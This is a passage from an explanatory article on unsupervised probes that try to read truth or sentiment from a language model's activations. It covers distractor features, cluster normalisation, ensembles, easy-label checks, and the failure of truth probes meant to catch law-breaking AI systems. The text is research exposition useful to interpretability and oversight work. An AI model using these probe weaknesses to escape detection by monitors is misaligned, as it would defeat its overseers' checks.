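The repair works when the distraction divides the pairs into clear groups that each contain both classes. If every Banana review were positive, centring that group would also remove the class information. Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable gain in the experiment with the professor, possibly because the professor names a different number for every problem, so the pairs in which the professor backs the first solution share little that a clustering algorithm could detect.

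The method also didn't change the effect of prompts that alter how carefully the model answers. On true and false claims that include common misconceptions, contrastive PCA scored 66% with a plain prompt and 79% with an instruction to take each claim literally and avoid popular myths, whether or not the pairs were clustered. *Cluster-norm* says that it doesn't address the difference between a model's own knowledge and knowledge the model attributes to a character.

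**Ensembles.** If the strongest direction is the wrong one, a weaker one may be right, as it was for COPA. Canavan and colleagues therefore combine many directions into ensembles. One version takes a vote among the directions. Another weights each direction by how well it does on an easy labelled task, so that a direction with an AUROC of 0.9 on that task gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance. Combining principal components fixed the failure on the question about factual correctness but not on the one about explicit comments. There is no obvious way to know in advance whether it will help on a new task.

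Labels from an easy task can rule out some wrong directions. A probe that has to classify number comparisons such as "Sixty is larger than forty" correctly can't rely on length or politeness alone. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on these comparisons alone, and also by adding the loss on the comparisons to the CCS loss on the target task. Both methods helped in some cases, but not reliably. Adding more kinds of easy statements made little difference in preliminary tests.

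The number comparisons don't mention a professor, so they can't rule out a direction that would follow one. Everyone also agrees that sixty is larger than forty, so truth, popular belief and the model's own output all fit the labels equally well. Mallen and colleagues note the same ambiguity in Alice's questions.

One could instead require the probe to satisfy more kinds of consistency. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to rule out crude distractions like Banana and Shed, but not features that track the beliefs of a well-simulated person, because those beliefs are as consistent as knowledge. Burns suggested in 2022 that there might be few enough such features to examine one by one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because predicting internet text rewards a model for keeping track of what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

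### Truth and ordinary classes

Most of these objections were aimed at probes for truth, and they are less serious for a class such as sentiment. A person can tell whether a review is positive, so the finished probe can be checked against human labels. Suppose someone labels 30 reviews and accepts the probe if it gets at least 21 right, whichever of its two sides is called positive. A probe that follows an unrelated feature passes about 4% of the time, and one with 85% accuracy passes about 99% of the time. The probe is then no longer strictly label-free, but labelling 30 texts costs little, even if they are contracts.

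A random sample is less good at catching a feature that is correlated with the class. If a probe detects warm wording, and warm wording goes with praise in 80% of reviews, the probe will usually pass. A better test includes reviews whose wording doesn't match their verdict, such as sarcastic praise. Ten of those would reveal the problem, since the probe will probably get nearly all of them wrong.

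Another check, which needs no labels, is to add a cue at random, as Farquhar and colleagues did with Alice's opinion, then retrain the probe and see whether its predictions follow the cue. If they do, the intended class isn't salient enough, in this model and with this prompt, to ensure that the probe finds it rather than some other feature. This check only covers distractions that someone has thought of.

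Probes for truth are hardest to check on the questions where checking matters most. People can label easy statements, but truth and common opinion agree on those, so the labels can't show which one the probe has found. On hard questions, the labels may be wrong or missing. Farquhar and colleagues point out that if the aim is to find out what the model itself knows, there is no well-defined way to establish the right labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that if a probe meant to catch law-breaking AI systems has learned the wrong feature, the error may go unnoticed until the probe misses a serious violation.
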